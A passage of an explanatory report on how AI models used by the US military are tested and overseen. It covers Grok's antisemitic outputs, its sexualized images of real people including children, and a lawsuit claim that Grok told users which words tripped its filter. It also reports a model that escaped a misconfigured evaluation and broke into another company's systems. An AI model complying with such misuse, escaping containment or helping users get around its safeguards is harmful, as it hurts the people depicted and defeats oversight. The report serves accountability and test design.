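According to PolitiFact, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend before the posts, telling it to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 9 July the company replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a release it had planned before the incident. Any improvement after that date could have come from deleting the old instructions, from the pause or from the new model.

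Grok 4 soon produced a related failure. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". In MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, xAI says it investigated and mitigated this problem immediately. The second failure had a different cause, so it doesn't contradict Lim's account, but it does show that deleting the old instructions had not stopped that kind of output. A regression test built from the posts of 8 July could easily have missed the surname failure.

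xAI had made an earlier repair too. In May 2025, Grok generated text expressing doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification and promised checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. Two months later, an unintended change put old instructions back into use. The new checks may have covered the text of the prompts but not the code that selected them.

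Fourteen senators and two House members from both parties asked Musk about this in a letter of 21 July 2025, available on the U.S. Senate website (2025). They asked what tests xAI ran before each update, whether any covered antisemitism or violence against Jews, and whether there had been warning signs before the May and July releases. They requested answers by 11 August, but no reply appears to be public. In her separate letter to the House members, Lim said xAI performs "extensive evaluations" before any update, which describes its process but doesn't provide test results.

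### The images of early 2026

In the next failure, users deliberately misused the model. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them look undressed or sexualized. The company says it does not allow such images of real people on X without their consent, and making them is a crime in some countries. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, around 23,000 of them depicting children, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

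X first limited image editing on the network to paying subscribers. DW reports that on 14 January X announced it had blocked all users from having the Grok account edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked some image generation in places where such images are illegal.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters then tested the separate Grok chatbot. Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often warning that the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time.

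By the formula given earlier, the fall between the two rounds was 14 points, with an interval from about −3 to 32. The improvement may be real, but there were too few prompts to establish it. Prompts by the same nine people are probably related, which would widen the interval further. Reuters had no figures from before 14 January, so its tests cannot show how much the announced repairs achieved. The company answered "Legacy Media Lies" and would not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

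Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the flood of images. The announced block is a plausible cause, since it applied to that account. The same company's chatbot remained open to the same misuse, so whether version B is an improvement depends on which deployment it refers to.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes another analysis from mid-January, in which a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. That is troubling, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards stopped people from making such content. If most users who wanted ordinary pictures went elsewhere, the share of explicit content would rise without any change in the model.

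In October 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, said it had gathered its evidence about X but had not decided whether the company had broken its duties. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies. Virginia alleges that shortly before the filing, state investigators could still get Grok to sexualize ordinary photographs of real people, and that Grok did not ask about consent. It also alleges that when Grok blocked a request, it explained which words had triggered the filter and suggested alternatives, which would have helped users adapt to its safeguards. These are claims in a lawsuit, and the press reports do not include the number of attempts.

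SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, replied that it had promptly tightened protections whenever "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) also quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, who argues that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If he is right, the company designed the product to do some of what it now calls misuse, and a fair before-and-after comparison would need to separate those outputs from the ones the company tried to prevent.

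### What the Department had to go on

The Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, shortly after the antisemitic posts. In December it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, according to its release *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* (2026) reports that Hegseth said on 12 January 2026 that Grok would join the Department's networks, and that he aimed to have it there by the end of the month. X announced the block on its Grok account on 14 January. The model reached GenAI.mil on 31 August.

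Some officials had warned against using Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports, largely from unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency found security concerns particular to Grok in a November 2024 review. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, wrote that Grok's failures reflected a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In memos, the Pentagon's responsible-AI team, under Matthew Johnson, questioned whether Grok met government ethics and standards. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

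The security agency's review is weak evidence about Grok as it was in August 2026, because it covered a version almost two years older. The GSA finding is more relevant, since a military version could resemble an "unguarded configuration" if a contractor left out the filters that surround the public product. But the prompts and failure rates are not public. The sources also said that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, for example in wargames. If a fix made Grok refuse every hostile role, the Department could no longer use it for this.

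The GSA answered that it rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, and had followed its procedures. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department was excited to work with xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

Members of Congress asked the Department for evidence several times. In 2025 ten House Democrats asked whether it had audited Grok to ensure that the Department's version would not repeat the antisemitic outputs. In early 2026 Jon Ossoff and five other Democratic senators asked what safeguards would apply, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). In a letter of 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Department had run any test and evaluation of Grok, what it had tested, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that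 the two agencies and Johnson's team had raised. She wanted answers by 30 March.

On 6 July Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again, saying the Department had still not given Congress or the public any meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She was a critic of the contract, but she would know whether the Department had answered her. Neither the Department nor xAI appears to have published test results for Grok since then.

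Grok's Impact Level 5 clearance covers only data protection. On the day of the launch, an unnamed official told Vincent that the Department was "moving at wartime speed" and wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor. Neither the clearance nor the official's statement shows whether the Department tested Grok. It may have done so privately during the seven months between Hegseth's target and the launch, and may have found the model satisfactory.

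xAI's own explanation also makes its public repairs less relevant to the Department. If the fault of July 2025 lay in the bot's connection to X, then a government version without that connection never had the fault, and fixing it did not make that version any safer. The same goes for a block that applies only to the Grok account on X. The public record therefore contains no evidence that the version on defence networks resists earlier misuse better than its predecessors did, and none that it resists it worse.

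### A sound comparison

To check whether its repaired assistant still compiles forbidden profiles, a headquarters could store the original version with its filters, instructions and a database of invented people, and connect the repaired version to an identical database. People who had no part in the repair would write the tests and keep them hidden from the engineers, who would work from other examples of the failure. Before the study starts, the headquarters would set the grading rule, the number of attempts and the largest increase in wrongful refusals it will accept.

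The hidden tests include 400 forbidden requests from many unrelated families and 5,000 legitimate ones based on real work. Both versions of the model receive every request, and graders mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.

For the adaptive part, the headquarters recruits 24 analysts who have not attacked either version before. It randomly assigns 12 to each version, so that no one carries lessons from one to the other. Each analyst has 20 hours, the same tools and reward, and a description of the safeguards on the version they are attacking. If the testers of version B had less time or a smaller reward, B could look stronger because they gave up sooner. People who have defeated version A in the past can form an additional group, with their results reported separately, since they may be best at finding weaknesses that remain after the repair.

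Suppose the results are these:

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden forbidden requests that succeeded | 80 of 400 (20%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Testers who obtained a full profile within 20 hours | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 50 of 5,000 (1.0%) | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) |

Version B is better on both measures of misuse. If the versions were equally hard to defeat, a split between the testers at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time. But the fixed tests alone would have overstated Version B's resistance to misuse, because a quarter of the determined testers still got a profile from it even though it blocked 97% of the hidden requests.

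Wrongful refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. If the headquarters decided in advance to accept an increase of up to one point, version B passes. If its limit was half a point, the test was too small to show whether version B stays within it, and the headquarters would need to test more legitimate requests before approving the repair.

After installation, the headquarters reruns part of the hidden set on the live network to check that users have the version it tested. It repeats this whenever someone changes the model, a filter or the standing instructions, and replaces any tests that the vendor's engineers have seen.

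## Who can check the vendor's claims

A headquarters that can run its own comparison does not have to trust the vendor's result. Members of Congress, allied governments and the public cannot log in to a defence network, so they depend on tests run by others. The value of those tests depends on the testers' methods and their freedom to find and report failures.

### Four tests of independence

Testers' independence depends partly on who chooses the questions, who has access to the system, who pays, and who may publish the results. A vendor that chooses the questions can leave out a subject its model does badly on. Testers without access to the military version can only guess how it differs from the public one. Testers who hope for more work from the same client have a reason to be lenient.

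Testers' right to publish matters even if they are all honest. Suppose a model complies with 5% of attempts at misuse, and its vendor hires ten teams that make 100 attempts each. There is about a 31% chance that at least one team succeeds no more than once. If the vendor decides which reports to release, it can publish only that team's report, and readers will see a success rate of 1% or less.

The table applies the four questions to six kinds of tester. It describes the usual arrangement, which a contract or a law can change.

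| Tester | Chooses the questions | Access | Pays | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | The whole model, but little of its classified use | Vendor | Vendor |
| Testing contractor | Usually the client | Whatever the client allows | Client | Usually the client |
| Department's own testers | Department | The deployed system, but not always the model's inner workings | Department | Department |
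| Civilian institute | Institute | Unreleased models, if the vendor agrees | Government | Institute, if the administration allows it |
| Congressional auditor | Auditor, often at a legislator's request | Public products and agency records | Congress | Auditor, unless an agency restricts the material |
| Outside researcher | Researcher | Public products | University, charity or employer | Researcher |

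Vendors know their models best but are the least independent. In the summer of 2025, after the Department of Defense awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, a reporter asked the companies about the contracts. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, only Anthropic answered. Its official mentioned "rigorous safety testing", a certificate for how the company manages AI, and public rankings in which Claude resisted attacks well, but gave no details of tests done with or for the Department. The rankings are the most relevant evidence, but they presumably covered commercial versions of the model.

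A testing contractor may have skills that its client lacks, but it is not necessarily more careful. A contractor called Irregular misconfigured a cyber evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Outside researchers have the most freedom to choose their questions and publish what they find. But GenAI.mil requires a military login, so they can test only related models that are available to the public.

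GAO's covert tests showed that a congressional auditor can publish findings over the vendors' objections. GAO has less freedom when it audits the Department, which can restrict what the public sees. In 2026 defence officials blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years, by marking it as controlled unclassified information. GAO also cannot force an agency to act. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies in March that GAO's views are "not binding".

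### The Department's own testers

The Department's testers can examine the system that soldiers actually use and learn which missions it serves. But they work for an organization that wants to deploy AI quickly, and some of their offices are short of staff.

By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, but officials said they were unlikely to hire during the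 office's reorganization, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026).

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is probably the most independent tester inside the Department. By law, the director must be appointed solely for fitness for the job, without regard to political affiliation, and the office reports to Congress every year. The office oversees tests of weapon systems, so it could review a language model built into a major weapon but would probably never review a chatbot that drafts memos.

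On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian positions, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff, and to end its contractor support within seven days. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

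Published figures for the office's size before the 2025 cut differ. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the cut, and vacancies may explain why its civilian count is lower than GAO's. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, which may include posts that GAO's table leaves out. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilian positions and has regained only some of them.

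The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about 3.0 before the staff cut to 3.8 in January 2026, according to GAO.

The recovery has been uneven, which matters for AI. The cyber assessment unit fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose back to 9, while the land warfare unit fell from 19 to 4 and had only 5 in January. The office also abolished a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies.

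Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that she saw the cut as a sign that the Department wanted to adopt AI faster, without the rigorous checks that had existed since the 1980s. She argued that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of the supplier's claims, and that the commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for such systems. Small errors in office work could also accumulate and reach people who make operational decisions. Her argument is strongest for models that support operations. The cut is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the office already dealt mainly with weapons before the cut.

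Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Department's first joint AI centre, criticised it more moderately. Officials had told DefenseScoop that they would assess the models' risks during prototyping and follow "risk management practices", but had not mentioned test and evaluation. Shanahan thought they should have said plainly that they would work with the vendors on testing. He thought confidence in a model requires both the company's own results and the government's ability to test for itself. The government could do much more if vendors gave it the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anthropic said it does not share them.

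The Department can reply that people also die when equipment arrives late. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", so that troops would get new equipment sooner. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. But an office with too few testers is less likely to detect such a fault. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that shortfalls were more likely to go undocumented.

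The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as director in December 2025, and she started the following March. By May the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected its testing, but by June it was analysing its workforce and workload. On 30 July Henninger restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, which people now need a military identity card to read.

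### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small institute within the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The new agreements cover tests before a model's release, assessments afterwards and security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

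The institute looks for dangers to national security, such as a model's ability to break into computers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that vendors also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers can use these to learn what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards, but they need the normal version to find out how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

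The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which are useful because some questions involve secret information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. A vendor cannot easily check this alone, and the same is true of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge.

Little of this work is public. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the institute deleted its May announcement within days at the White House's request and was later ordered to stop communicating with the public. In June an executive order set up a voluntary programme for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Officials ask vendors to submit such models 30 days in advance, according to Semafor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House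 finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Only participating companies may see it.

The public accounts of the agreements do not describe any power for the institute to stop a release, but other parts of the government can. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos model and the public version, Fable, because officials believed that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the order had no technical basis. The two sides later settled and the company released the models, but outsiders could not judge who had been right without seeing the test results.

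The Department itself can refuse to install a model on a defence network, so a bad result from the institute could stop a military deployment if the Department learned of it and chose to act. No public rule appears to require that the Department be told or that it act. In May the administration considered requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), but the programme the administration created in June was voluntary.

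The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In August it had about 30 staff, roughly a third as many as its British counterpart. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, by November the center had no permanent director and had published no regular safety assessments since the summer, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement could make it harder for the center to publish results that embarrass the administration.

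The institute is still doing some work. In October its partner Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models tested answered accurately about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. This is a useful warning about safeguards, at least when the user is not entitled to the answers.

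### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and see failed tests that a company might otherwise not disclose.

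Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors. The administration has not specified how it will monitor such commitments, according to Head Topics. On 16 October three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The practices also recommend independent outside auditors and ask companies to tell the public about incidents where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

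Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the terms on which its embedded evaluators will work. Their pledges deal mainly with access. If a company pays the evaluators, picks their questions and approves their reports, they will be only slightly more independent than its own staff. A contract could fix much of this by requiring that evaluators be paid from a shared fund and allowed to publish after a short security review.

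Even with better access to Anthropic, an evaluator could not see what defence users do with Claude on an air-gapped network, because Anthropic cannot see it either. To check that use, the Department would have to give its own evaluator access to the network.

### What a contract can demand

A customer can also require the vendor to supply evidence. In October 2026 the Department issued guidance on language model contracts to implement President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". The order requires models used by the government to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty.

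Under the guidance, vendors may have to provide a usage policy, model documentation, resources for users and a way to report outputs that seem to violate the principles. Officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards if the intended use or the risk justifies it. If the Department sends written notice of an apparent violation, the vendor has 15 business days to respond. The duties are material terms of the contract, so the Department can take action if the vendor fails to correct a violation. They also apply to subcontractors, according to MeriTalk, although officials may adapt the wording to each purchase.

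The Department could use much the same clause against misuse. If a reviewer found that an assistant had compiled a forbidden profile, the Department would send the vendor the model version and either the transcript or an invented example that produces the same failure. By the deadline, the vendor would have to report how often it could reproduce the failure, what had caused it and how it planned to fix it. Later it would have to supply test results for the old and new versions.

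However, misuse is harder to report than bias. A reader can often tell from an answer alone whether it is false or slanted, but the same profile may be lawful for one analyst and forbidden to another. The vendor would need information about the user's authority that the Department may not want to share. The Department may also be at fault, for instance if an administrator gave the analyst access to the wrong database. A clause that binds only the vendor would not make the Department investigate its own part in the failure.

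The three-week deadline would also need to change. It is reasonable for a dispute about a slanted answer but too long for a method that gets weapon designs out of the model. For the most severe cases, a contract could require the vendor to acknowledge the report within a day and make a temporary fix within a few days. It should also let users report wrongful refusals in the same way, because a vendor that risks a penalty only for forbidden answers would have an incentive to make its model refuse too much.

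### Britain's JSP 936

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936*, a directive to its own staff on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It covers AI across the armed forces and the ministry, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Project teams must assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Each of the main defence organizations has a senior officer responsible for AI.

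The British rules therefore make a named official accountable for each chatbot, which is a clear advantage over the American directive. But they do less to make testing independent, because the ministry still largely chooses the questions, controls access, pays for the tests and decides what to release. *JSP 936* does not appear to require the ministry to publish test results, so outsiders have little way of knowing how well officials follow it.

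### Secrecy and disclosure

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A prompt that gets past a safeguard is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the model, and a list of test tasks can reveal how a headquarters plans to use the model. Details that are harmless alone can also become dangerous in combination. The Department gave this reason for restricting its test office's annual reports, arguing that adversaries could use AI to assemble "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

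That argument is fairly weak for the old reports, because many had been public for years and foreign governments have surely kept copies. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, has put an archive of them online. The argument is stronger for future reports, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. Congress could change that law if it were convinced of the danger.

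Secrecy also hides mistakes in the tests themselves. Readers can weigh GAO's finding about the four chatbots against OpenAI's much milder count only because both are public. If only one had been published, the models would have looked much more dangerous or much safer, depending on which. Readers can't check the Department's comparison of replacements for Claude in this way because it is unpublished.

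One compromise is to let reviewers with security clearances check the work. They should come from outside the office that ran the tests, and they need the original transcripts as well as the summary. Even a small sample can expose careless grading. If graders wrongly recorded 5% of 2,000 attempts as refusals, a reviewer who rechecked 100 attempts at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, who should therefore have the right to say publicly that they disagree with the official result, even if they cannot explain why.

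The Department could also publish summary statistics for each kind of misuse, including the model version, the number of attempts and successes, the testers' hours and the rate of wrongful refusals. A figure such as "12 successes in 400 attempts to obtain a forbidden profile" gives an attacker very little help, since it does not reveal which attempts worked. Officials may need to merge small categories that would otherwise reveal a mission.

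It is easy to report only favourable statistics, so the Department should announce each test in advance and publish a digital fingerprint of the question file. Cleared reviewers could later use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the questions. A neutral body can hold the questions. The US standards agency, NIST, is starting a programme that evaluates volunteers' models on test data it keeps secret, and defence tests could work the same way on a classified network.

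Releasing the prompts after a delay would let outsiders examine them too. Security researchers often give a software company time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. The timing is harder with language models, because an attack on one version may also work on its successor, and an air-gapped network may still run a model that the public stopped using months earlier. But a long delay makes the prompts less useful to anyone deciding whether to buy the current model. The Department could publish the statistics when it deploys a model and hold back the prompts until all its networks have replaced that model and testers have confirmed that the prompts no longer work on the new one.
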